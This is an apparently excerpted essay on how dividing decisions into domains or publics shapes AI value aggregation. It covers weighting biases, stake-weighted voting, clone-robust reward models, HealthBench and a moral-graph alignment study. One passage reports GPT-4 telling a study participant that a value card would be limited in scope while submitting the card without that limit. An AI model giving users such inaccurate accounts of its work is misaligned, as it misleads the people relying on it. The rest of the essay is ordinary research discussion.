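Here sₖ(x) is the score of option x in domain k, and the weights add up to 1. The AI picks the option with the highest total. Nobody has to classify the festival as a health question or a cultural one, and a large harm in one domain can outweigh small benefits in two others.

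Suppose that cancelling the festival scores 0 in every domain, while holding it scores −6 for health, +2 for the economy and +3 for culture. With equal weights, holding it averages −1/3, so the AI cancels it. But the designers might have split culture into worship and the arts, or health into infections and pressure on hospitals. If each part keeps the score of the whole and all domains are still weighted equally, splitting only culture raises the average to +1/2 and the AI holds the festival. Splitting only health lowers the average to −7/4, so the AI still cancels it.

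| Domains on the list | Scores for holding the festival | Weighted total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, economy, culture | −6, +2, +3 | −1/3 | Cancel |
| Health, economy, worship, arts | −6, +2, +3, +3 | +1/2 | Hold |
| Infections, hospitals, economy, worship, arts | −6, −6, +2, +3, +3 | −4/5 | Cancel |

People's views on the festival are the same in every row. In this example, the festival goes ahead exactly when culture has at least twice as many parts as health. Its supporters therefore have a reason to divide culture into more parts, and its opponents have a reason to do the same with health.

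Equal weights are also less neutral than they look, because their meaning depends on how the scores are scaled. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, explains that analysts usually convert scores to a scale from 0 to 1, and that a weight should reflect how much moving from the worst level to the best matters. If each domain gives 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other, cancelling wins only in health, and equal weights favour the festival by 2/3 to 1/3. To restore the original result, the weights would have to be 6/11 for health, 2/11 for the economy and 3/11 for culture. Simple addition also assumes separable preferences, so the AI would have to score the festival and the limit on gatherings together.

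### Weights that depend on the list

Designers could ask people how much each domain matters, but the weight people give a domain also depends on how finely it is divided. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight the attributes of three objectives, using three, four, five or six attributes in total. Objectives received significantly more weight when they were described in more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though the effect was somewhat weaker with those that derived the weights from holistic judgements. Weber and colleagues suggest that the added detail makes people more likely to notice an objective and think of it.

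Pöyhönen found another cause. People often give numbers that reflect only the order of their preferences, and the analyst then converts these numbers into shares. If someone gives culture 100 points, health 90 and the economy 80, culture gets 37 percent of the total. If culture is split into worship and the arts, the same person might give worship 100, health 90, the arts 80 and the economy 70, which raises culture's share to 53 percent.

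The same habit can lower a share. If culture gets 30 points, health 20 and the economy 10, culture has half the total. Someone who then splits culture into worship and the arts, and ranks health above worship, might give health 40, worship 30, the economy 20 and the arts 10, which leaves culture with 40 percent. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports an experiment in which dividing an attribute sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it.

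Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that earlier researchers drew conclusions about individuals from group averages, which tend towards equal weights. That is a fair criticism of the psychological research, but an AI serving a large public might well use the average. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, report that the average weight of an objective in a large group tends to be about 1/n when there are n objectives. Splitting culture into two domains would then raise its share of the weight from about a third to about half, almost as if the domains were weighted equally.

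The scores can depend on the list too, because a health score relies on estimates of risk. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies in which people's probabilities leaned towards an equal share for every event listed. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. For example, suppose an official thinks the chance of a serious outbreak is 10 percent but writes down a figure halfway between that and an equal share. The official would write about 22 percent on a form that lists the outbreak and two other outcomes, but about 13 percent on a form that lists the outbreak and five others.

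Peer Community In, a peer-review service, describes a 2025 replication by Ding and Feldman of related experiments from 2003. They tested 603 American participants and found the effect in most scenarios, but it was weaker than in the original studies.

Most experiments on weights used students and hypothetical decisions, so Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real environmental and energy projects. Their findings mostly agreed with the earlier research. The structure of the list could substantially affect the weights, though they found no evidence that people tend to weight everything equally. This is useful support, but comparisons between projects can't fully separate a list's effect from people's reasons for structuring it that way.

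Attempts to remove the bias have had mixed results. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training with local residents and students who were weighting goals for managing a lake and river system. Marttunen and colleagues cite this as one of two studies in which the bias appeared despite instructions to avoid it. Pöyhönen had more success with training, but only in small groups.

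Another approach is to correct the weights afterwards. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) tested a model in which people begin with equal weights and adjust them too little. Employees of an electricity company weighted environmental and economic goals twice, once in a single list and once branch by branch. The model fitted their answers and could then be used to estimate what their weights would have been without the bias. The correction depends on the model's accuracy, because nobody can observe the true weights.

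An AI that used extrapolated volitions might avoid some of this bias, because a well-informed person could notice that two lists describe the same concerns. Fox and Clemen found less bias among people who knew more about the subject. But leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible, and an AI would have to use answers that already contain the bias to learn what people want.

### Fixing the totals before dividing

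A natural reply is that splitting culture shouldn't give it more weight. If health, the economy and culture each have a third, then worship and the arts should get a sixth each. Holding the festival then scores −6/3 + 2/3 + 3/6 + 3/6, which is still −1/3. The total stays the same however a domain is divided, as long as the parts' weights add up to the domain's weight and the domain's score is the weighted average of the parts' scores.

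The designers would have to follow the rule at every level. Suppose culture's +3 is the average of +7 for worship and −1 for the arts, because the festival draws audiences away from theatres. Someone then divides worship into prayer and pilgrimage, each scoring +7, and weights the three parts of culture equally. Culture's score rises to 13/3. The total becomes +1/9, so the festival goes ahead, although culture still has a third of the weight.

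Even when applied at every level, the rule preserves only the weights set by the original list of domains. A region that began with three equal domains would cancel the festival, while one that began with health, the economy, worship and the arts would hold it. Fixing the totals would preserve both results however the domains were later divided. Groups would then compete to have their concern listed as a main domain, since experiments in Marttunen and colleagues' review found that an objective gets more weight when it appears higher in the hierarchy.

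People would also need to know what they were weighting. Some analysts have tried to prevent the bias by hiding the parts until participants have weighted the main objectives. But people may not think of everything a broad label covers. Someone who learns that "culture" includes funerals may have a good reason to give it more weight, and hiding the parts prevents that correction as well as the bias.

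A permanent total is also a problem because weights should depend on how much is at stake in each decision. In an example from Marttunen and colleagues, a new option widens the gap between the cheapest and most expensive choices from €100,000 to €500,000. If the other ranges stay the same, the weight on cost should rise. An AI could keep its weights constant only if a score of −6 for health represented the same amount of harm in every decision.

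### Weighting people by their stakes

An AI could avoid weighting domains by weighting people instead. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much the available options affect their interests. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a function that can give more importance to people who are badly off. In a vote between x and y, the weight of person i's vote is:

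|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

If f is the square root, a wealthy trader whose interests would fall from 100 to 81 has a weight of 10 − 9, or 1. A poor trader whose interests would fall from 16 to 4 has a weight of 4 − 2, or 2, despite losing less in absolute terms.

If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests better, x beats y exactly when its supporters' total gain is greater than its opponents' total loss. Equivalently, the sum of f(Iᵢ(x)) over all people is greater than the sum of f(Iᵢ(y)). Because the options are ranked by a single number each, the ranking can't contain cycles, whereas an ordinary majority's preferences can.

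The formula has no term for domains, so dividing culture into worship and the arts has no direct effect. But whoever measures a person's interests could carelessly count one of them twice. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, say that the weight of a vote should depend on how many of the voter's interests the decision affects, how important each one is to the voter, and how much the decision affects it. If an AI listed prayer and pilgrimage as two interests instead of one, worshippers would gain influence unless the AI also reduced the importance of each.

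Angell and Huseby accept weighting by stakes but object to building a theory of justice into the weights. They argue that people disagree about what justice requires and should settle the matter democratically. This is a serious objection, because whoever chooses f decides how much extra influence the badly off will have. They also object that two equally well-off people would have equal stakes even if a decision hardly affected one of them. This objection is weaker, because the formula gives hardly any weight to a person whose interests barely change.

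The two proposals also differ in how they separate one decision from another. Angell and Huseby measure each person's stake "for each decision separately" and take the list of decisions as given. In a simple version of their main example, each of three people gains 10 from a different proposal and loses 3 from each of the other two. Every proposal fails two to one when votes are equal, but when votes are weighted by stakes, each passes 10 to 6 and everyone ends up 4 better off.

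This is harder when decisions are linked. Suppose a worshipper values an unrestricted festival at +10, no festival at 0 and a festival limited to fifty people at −2. If the authorities lift the limit on gatherings, the worshipper has a stake of 10 in holding the festival. If they keep it, the worshipper has a stake of 2 in cancelling. Until the authorities decide on the limit, the worshipper has no definite stake in the festival as a separate decision.

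Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes separately for every pair of options. If each option is a complete package, such as a festival with the limit in force, nobody has to decide where one issue ends and the next begins. They admit that comparing options in pairs may be tedious. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 packages and 523,776 pairs, which is far too many for a town meeting, though an AI could manage them.

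They also consider the objection that anyone able to measure stakes so precisely would already know the best decision and wouldn't need a vote. They reply that officials may know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option those people favour. An AI that could predict extrapolated volitions would know both, so it could compute the sum for each package. It would then have a single extrapolation base for every question, and the separate publics would have no role.

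### Equal power over many issues

Another way to keep everybody in the base is to give each person the same total power and let them choose where to use it. Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl, in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, define equal power as the ability to impose the same total cost on everyone else. They treat each issue as a number, such as how many pilgrims may attend or how late the market stays open. Person i's utility from an outcome x is:

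uᵢ(x) = −cᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − yᵢⱼ)²

Here yᵢⱼ is the person's ideal result on issue j, wᵢⱼ is how much the person cares about that issue, and cᵢ is a factor that puts different people's utilities on a common scale. Starting from a proposed outcome, each person may shift it towards their ideal by an amount δᵢⱼ on each issue, within this limit:

Σⱼ qⱼδᵢⱼ² ≤ γ

The number qⱼ is the total weight society puts on issue j, so people use up their power faster on issues that matter more to others. The limit γ is the same for everyone. Immorlica and colleagues look for an outcome at which the desired shifts cancel out, extra power would be worth the same to everyone, and total utility on the common scale is as high as possible. They prove that such an outcome exists, with an error that shrinks to zero as the number of people grows. When there is only one issue, this outcome is the median of people's ideals.

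The result doesn't depend on the units. Counting pilgrims in thousands instead of hundreds changes δ and q in ways that cancel out. An older method by Hylland and Zeckhauser leaves out q, so its result can change with the units.

Splitting an issue is sure to leave the outcome unchanged only if people divide their weights correctly between the parts, which they often failed to do in the experiments. Suppose γ is 1, q is 4 for the size of the festival, and someone uses all their power on it. That person can move the size by 1/2, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1. The designers then split the issue into attendance in the first five days and attendance in the last five. If everyone divides their weight equally between the halves, each q is 2 and the person can still move both by 1/2, so the split makes no difference. If everyone puts the full original weight on each half, each q is 4 and the person can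 move them by only about 0.35. The festival's size then counts twice as much against the other issues, which can change the final outcome.

The definition of equal power still makes sense when the axes are redrawn to mix two issues, because it refers only to outcomes, gains and costs. But the proof assumes that each person's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each issue, so it doesn't cover someone whose ideal number of pilgrims depends on how strict the limit on gatherings is. A different pair of axes might remove this dependence if everybody linked the two issues in the same way, but if worshippers and doctors link them differently, there may be no pair that works for both.

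### Duplicated options in AI training

Companies that train language models already have to combine many people's judgements into one score. They often use a reward model, a program that scores possible answers so that training can favour the ones people prefer. A developer who wants answers to be accurate, safe and polite can score each quality separately and add the scores with weights, using the same formula as for domains. If the weights are equal, listing "polite" and "friendly" as separate qualities could give good manners double weight.

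Reward models usually learn from people who compare two answers at a time. In the standard method, if the model gives answers a and b the rewards r(a) and r(b), the predicted chance that someone prefers a is:

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that near-duplicate answers ("approximate clones") can distort the rewards this method learns. The method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the data, so an answer ranks higher if the data contain many near-copies of an answer it beats.

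Suppose there are three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. People prefer art to romance 60 percent of the time, romance to food 80 percent of the time, and art to food 55 percent of the time. If each description is scored by its average win rate against all the descriptions, counting 50 percent against itself or a copy, romance wins. Adding a copy of the romance description makes art win instead.

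| Answer | Average win rate with three answers | With a copy of the romance answer |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 56.7% | 55.0% |
| Art | 55.0% | 56.3% |

Procaccia and colleagues found a change of this kind in a test in which one language model both wrote descriptions of Paris and imitated three types of reader. With the standard method, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward at first, but those about art overtook them when the data contained more clones.

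Their remedy is to weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two near-duplicates then roughly share the weight one would have had alone. With these weights, the rewards in the test stayed about the same. They also prove that the rewards change arbitrarily little if the added answer is similar enough to an existing one. The proof assumes that people value similar answers similarly and that the data accurately reflect how often people prefer each answer to each of the others, but in practice an answer may appear in only one comparison. The paper doesn't estimate how common clones are.

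The method can't measure stakes either. Procaccia and colleagues prove that when two people disagree about two answers, no algorithm can always recover their average reward from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Their guarantee covers duplicated answers but not duplicated qualities or domains. For the festival, it would help against someone who added nearly identical options, such as festivals for 5,000 and 5,010 people. It wouldn't cover splitting culture into worship and the arts, which keeps the same options but gives each one another score.

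Designers could try to extend the idea by making domains with similar scores share a weight, but matching scores can't show whether two domains repeat one concern or have the same score for separate reasons. If worship and the arts had matching scores on every option, they would count as one domain, and the festival's total would return to −1/3. But suppose the festival scores −2 on health, −2 on the economy and +3 on culture. With equal weights, the total is −1/3 and the AI cancels the festival. If health and the economy share a weight because their scores match, the total becomes +1/2 and the festival goes ahead, even though people can have good reason to fear both illness and lost income.

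## Who divides the domains inside AI systems

Splitting a domain can change an AI's decision even when nobody's values change, so it matters who chooses the domains. Developers already make a similar choice when they set separate standards for a model's answers on one subject. OpenAI, for example, had physicians write the standards for a test of health conversations. In another project, researchers collected values from the general public and used a language model to sort them by context.

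### Doctors' criteria for health conversations

OpenAI released the health test, HealthBench, in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the test. It has 5,000 conversations in seven themes, and graders judge a model's answers along five axes, using criteria physicians wrote. A harder subset of 1,000 conversations makes models' limitations easier to see.

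The survey reports that leading models doubled their average scores within a year. But their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. Doctors are well placed to spot such failures, which is a good reason to let them write the criteria.

Suppose a man with diabetes asks a model whether he can keep a month-long religious fast. The cheaper of his two possible medicines could make his blood sugar dangerously low when he hasn't eaten, and he can barely afford the other. His question involves treatment, cost and religious duty. If HealthBench included it, the physicians' criteria would apply to the whole answer, because including a question in the test classifies it as a health conversation.

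Those criteria can be broad. A doctor with many fasting patients might reward an answer that took the fast seriously or asked about money, but would still decide how much each part counted. The example below applies invented criteria to two answers. Answer A clearly warns about low blood sugar and ignores everything else. Answer B deals well with cost and duty but is too vague about the danger to earn any points for it.

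| Who writes the criteria | Points for the warning | Points for cost | Points for religious duty | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 7 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Religious advisers | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

A good answer could satisfy both panels by explaining the danger, looking for a cheaper way to get the safer medicine, mentioning that many religions excuse the sick from fasting, and leaving the decision to the man. This makes advice an easier case than a festival during an outbreak, where the AI must decide for everyone. If a developer trained a model to score well on the test, though, the physicians' weights would influence the advice every user received.

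### Values sorted by context

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given context. They did not assign any subject to a profession. OpenAI funded the first run, as the group explains in *OpenAI x DFT*. The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation.

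Each participant picked one of three requests that a chatbot might receive. In the first, a Christian girl who was considering an abortion asked what she should do. In the second, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third asked what weapons the rioters had used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The process then had four steps:

1. GPT-4, a language model, interviewed participants about what they paid attention to in similar choices. It summarised each person's answers on a "values card", with a title and a list of things to attend to.
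2. The system merged cards that would direct people's attention to the same things.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the graph gained a link between the two values for that context.
4. PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages by their links, picked the winning values for each context.

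Here, one value is "wiser" than another if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other in that context. The wiser value might clarify what mattered about the other or balance it with further concerns. On the homework question, for example, participants agreed that moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity could be a gain in wisdom, because both aim at a sense of achievement. They did not rank igniting curiosity against a healthy family environment, because these are different goods.

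PageRank also counts indirect support. If some people judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, both judgments help D. In a simple vote, the judgment that A is wiser than B would not help D.

The finished moral graph had 85 values and 100 links. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their own value was placed fairly. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, in which participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. The moral graph scored higher on every question about legitimacy.

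In 60 of the conversations about abortion, participants said that they had had an abortion or considered one. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22 percent of those conversations, or about 13. As the researchers counted more people's judgments, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. A graph might therefore give weight to people who know an issue without anyone first naming them as the public for it. But this evidence covers only one value on one question, and few conversations.

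Klingefjord and colleagues expect some conflicts to have no balancing value, because one side can win only if the other loses. These conflicts should appear as cycles in the graph. The researchers found one small cycle and ignored its links when combining the results. For such conflicts, they suggest separate personalised models or another method, such as voting. Personalised models could give two people different advice about fasting, but they couldn't settle a decision that must be the same for everyone, such as whether to hold a festival.

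The 2024 paper doesn't report how a model trained on the graph behaves. The researchers were then training one on a larger graph, and a funding request on the project-funding site Manifund proposed producing an open dataset and a trained model in about four to six months. All three researchers later joined a much larger team for *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which extends the subject from aligning AI to aligning AI and institutions together.

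### How a model chose the contexts

A context in the graph is a short phrase about a morally important aspect of a situation, such as "When advising someone in distress". A language model, not the participants, generated these phrases from the three requests. To answer a new question, a model writes phrases that describe the conversation so far, finds matching phrases in the graph and follows the winning values attached to them. In one demonstration, values from the graph guided a conversation with a parent whose child did not want to take Ritalin.

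The model repeats this matching at every turn, because a user who starts with a practical question may later panic. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values for different contexts therefore support one another instead of competing. This is plausible for a conversation, where the model could help the man with diabetes understand the danger in one reply and talk about his faith in the next. But a decision about a festival during an outbreak can't be divided between replies. "When lives are at risk" and "when people want to worship together" describe the festival equally well, and the values attached to them might require opposite decisions.

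Contexts in the graph determine which values apply, but they don't officially determine whose values count. In practice, the system also influenced who voted on what, although nobody had set out to create separate publics. It showed each participant only three stories, chosen for their similarity to that person's own value, so people who cared about religious guidance probably judged more of the links between religious values.

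Participants also saw values from all three requests and chose the ones they thought wise for their own request. They approved 38.2 percent of the values from their own request and 38.3 percent of those from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that values carry over from one situation to another. But the system had again selected values similar to the participant's own, so the result may not hold for values chosen at random.

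In one published interview, a participant disputed a boundary. The participant began by calling abortion murder, and GPT-4 eventually drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", under which the chatbot would help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted this only for Christians, because encouraging Muslims or Buddhists to follow their religions would violate the participant's own faith. GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users. When the participant insisted on the limit again, GPT-4 thanked them and submitted the value, but the card in the transcript does not limit it to Christians.

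A chatbot for people of every religion can't easily adopt that participant's rule, so there was a good reason to leave it out. But the participant was objecting to where the value applied, and the process had no step for deciding that. GPT-4's reassurance also fits badly with the purpose of the graph, which was to guide a model that everyone might use.

GPT-4 also influenced the links, because it wrote the stories and was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias could affect the results and that a convincing story might sway people. They hope to replace these stories with real accounts of how people's values changed.

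### Whether models notice a mixed request

A model has to notice the conflict in the question about fasting before it can handle the question well. For *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 test prompts in which goals conflicted, affected groups disagreed or important information was missing, and gave them to four models. Of the 364 responses, 13.7 percent recognised the difficulty and handled it suitably, or 27.2 percent counting partial successes.

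Many of the other responses looked acceptable. Some were cautious or factually precise but skipped a necessary check or merged several groups' positions into one. Bao and colleagues present the test as a demonstration, not a ranking of models. They deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the figures don't measure how often models fail on ordinary requests.

Models were not asked to label requests by domain in the test, so it is still unknown whether a model would label the fasting question medical one time and religious another. A direct test would put the same request to a model in many wordings and record how often the label changed. It would then keep the wording fixed, change only the label and check whether the answer changed. An average could be misleading, because if a model labeled 90 out of 100 requests consistently, the other ten might be the cross-cutting ones, where the label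 matters most.

Bao and colleagues suggest detecting conflict with separate scoring models, one for each objective, instead of a single label. Each model would rank the possible answers, and strong disagreement between the rankings would be a warning. In the festival case, if the health scorer ranked cancellation first and the culture scorer ranked it last, the disagreement would show that the decision affected both domains. Somebody would still have to choose the scorers, and the method couldn't detect a conflict with a domain that had no scorer.

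Recent designs also make it technically easy to consult a different group of people's preferences for each subject. In Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a language model proposes several answers, and a "jury" of small models, each imitating one person's preferences, votes on them. A developer could use one jury for health and another for culture. In Freedman's tests on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, the jury's membership and the voting rule could both change the outcome substantially. Freedman picked jurors at random, with equal numbers from each period, and left better ways of choosing a representative jury to future work.

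### The partition comes before the publics

A public can't decide anything until someone has decided what it is for and who belongs to it. Miller describes the same difficulty for democracies, which need a rule about who may vote before they can hold their first vote. If another democratic body sets that rule, someone must already have decided who belongs to that body, and so on without end. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* raises a similar problem about procedures. Even a rule that all votes are equal rests on a value judgment, and a vote held under the rule can't justify that judgment.

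The simplest way to stop the regress is to let the developer choose how to divide the domains. Both projects did roughly this: OpenAI set the boundaries of its health test, and Klingefjord and colleagues picked three requests. People know whom to blame for a bad choice, and the developer can correct it quickly. But a developer has no special standing to decide whether a festival is a matter of health. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* suggests that this lack of standing is less serious where people have alternatives. An assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, but residents of a region whose services all depend on one AI have no such alternative.

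The developer could instead let the model divide decisions, which it could do far more finely than any written list. Klingefjord and colleagues consider a similar approach to values, giving a model a vague instruction to be good or wise and relying on what it already knows about context. They think this could work but warn that nobody could tell which values the model was using, and that these might be average values or ones biased by the training data. A division made inside the model would have the same drawbacks, and people who lost because of it might never find out. The developer would also keep much of the influence, though less visibly, because it would have chosen the data and training from which the model learned its categories.

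The affected groups could negotiate the boundaries themselves. Churches, hospitals and traders' associations already exist, so they could meet before any domains are drawn. They also know about overlaps that a developer would miss. But someone has to decide whom to invite, and people without an organisation may be left out. Miller adds that newcomers may gain little from a seat, because if they are a minority, the others can keep voting as before or even harden their position.

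The remaining option is for everyone's extrapolated volition to choose the partition once, after which the separate publics would decide particular issues. This option has the broadest claim to legitimacy, and in some cases everybody would agree to it. Suppose a region has three equal-sized groups and three issues, and each group cares most about a different issue. Each group values getting its way at 10 on that issue and at 1 on each of the others. On every issue, the other two groups want the opposite of what the most concerned group wants.

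| Who decides | Value to each group from its own issue | Value from the other two issues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by majority on each issue | 0 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Each group, on its own issue | 10 | 0 | 10 |

All three groups would choose separate publics. But if people could later redraw the boundaries one issue at a time, two groups would gain 1 each by taking an issue from the third. After three such changes, each group would be back at 2. The partition lasts only if people must accept or reject it as a whole, so whoever writes the rule for amending it has considerable power.

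The example only weakly supports separate publics, though, because if a single base weighted votes by people's stakes, each group would win its own issue by 10 to 2 without any partition.

Better information could also make agreement harder. People often accept a fair boundary because they don't know which disputes are coming. An extrapolated worshipper would know that an outbreak was likely during the festival and that the health public would cancel it, and might support a boundary mainly for its effect on the festival. People choosing a partition would then in effect be voting on whether to hold the festival.

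### Choosing boundaries for the values they serve

Valentini and Miller avoid the regress by judging a boundary by what it achieves, so it doesn't have to come from an earlier vote. Valentini thinks there is no general rule for who should decide. Marc should choose which charity gets his money because the money is his and voluntary giving is the point of charity. A lecturer should set the exam for a course because that usually produces fair exams. Several arrangements may be suitable for hiring a new colleague, and the best one depends on the department.

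She also separates who decides from how they should decide. Job candidates have much at stake but should not sit on the hiring committee. In many other cases, people without a vote can still expect those who have one to consider their interests. An AI might therefore let the culture public decide about the festival but require it to consider the people who could fall ill. This protects those people less than giving them a vote would, but more than a rule that treats their illness as an issue for someone else to decide.

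As an Italian living in Britain, Valentini could vote neither in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union nor in that year's American presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more to her, but exclusion from the referendum troubled her more, partly because Britain could easily have included people like her and partly because it seemed to be changing the terms on which they had moved there. If an AI moved festivals from the culture public to the health public, worshippers who had planned their lives around the old boundary could make a similar complaint, even if the new boundary was better.

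Miller looks for boundaries that promote political equality and solidarity. The interests of the people inside them should overlap enough that the same majority doesn't win every time. They should also care enough about one another to obey decisions they dislike and to avoid imposing divisive ones. Miller accepts that history set the borders of existing states somewhat arbitrarily, but he thinks a border can still be justified if the people inside it can live together as equals.

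This is a good reply to the regress, but it means accepting that the partition isn't neutral. Someone who puts religious duty above political equality would draw different lines and could ask why Miller's values should come first. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* notes that people may reasonably reject the assumptions behind any democratic procedure. Designers could rely only on values that nearly everyone shares, but the paper warns that such agreement may be too thin to guide an AI. Even if almost everyone agrees that people should count equally, they may still disagree about whether a festival belongs to health or culture.

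A boundary is easier to criticise when its designers state its purpose. If they say that separate publics exist to protect minorities, and the same minority loses every year, people can point out that the boundary has not done what they said it would. They couldn't make that criticism if the designers had presented the boundary as a natural division between subjects.

Valentini's approach is harder to apply to decisions that affect several domains. She starts from a practice, such as charity or teaching, and asks which arrangement best serves its values. A festival during an outbreak belongs to two practices, worship and disease control, and a different arrangement best serves the values of each. She could reasonably reply that designers should weigh all the values that bear on the case, but whoever does the weighing is then close to deciding about the festival itself.

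### One base for everything, and Cederborg's objection

Miller's argument for a stable body that decides many questions also supports keeping one base. Members of such a body will need one another's support on later questions, so they have more reason than a single-issue public to look for terms everyone can accept.

A single base can still use expertise. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* divides a judgment into identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength and combining them. Experts could handle some of these steps and the public the others. For the festival, epidemiologists could estimate infections and religious scholars could explain why the date matters, while everyone's considered values determined how much each reason counted. This keeps much of the specialised publics' knowledge without letting any of them make the decision. It doesn't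 protect a minority if the majority hears all the reasons and still doesn't care about the minority's concerns.

Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, objects to any AI that does what a group wants. A person already has wishes before anyone works out what that person would want on reflection, and so can object to a bad account of them. Billions of people have no single will until someone chooses a rule for settling their disagreements, including disagreements about the rule. Many reasonable rules are possible, each producing a different "will of humanity", and no group exists beforehand that could say which is right. Cederborg therefore thinks it is a mistake to hand the choice to a clever AI as if it were a technical problem with an answer to discover.

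The choice of rule could have terrible results. In one version of extrapolated volition, people's representatives bargain as though a lottery would settle their votes. Cederborg argues that a tiny group of hateful fanatics could dominate the result, because others would make large concessions to avoid the risk of their winning. Removing the lottery would fix this, but then any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else. An outcome that suits a group may be very bad for its members, just as a person who wants to be uploaded to a computer might accept the death of every cell in their body.

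This objection also applies to separate publics. A health public of a million people needs a rule for combining their wishes, and so does a culture public. A region with three publics would need three such rules and a way to choose the partition.

Cederborg's remedy is to give each person meaningful influence over any preferences the AI adopts about that person. Suppose Dave likes to crack his knuckles and everyone else wants him to become someone who doesn't. An AI that did what the group wanted would change him, unless it also had to meet Cederborg's condition. Neither a single base nor a set of large publics guarantees individuals this protection.

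But it also depends on dividing decisions, this time into those about Dave and those about other people. That is easy in the example because Cederborg stipulates that changing Dave would have no relevant side effects. A decision to hold the festival during an outbreak, however, is about both the worshippers who want to attend and the neighbours they might infect. Both groups would be entitled to influence the decision, and the condition doesn't determine whose influence should prevail.
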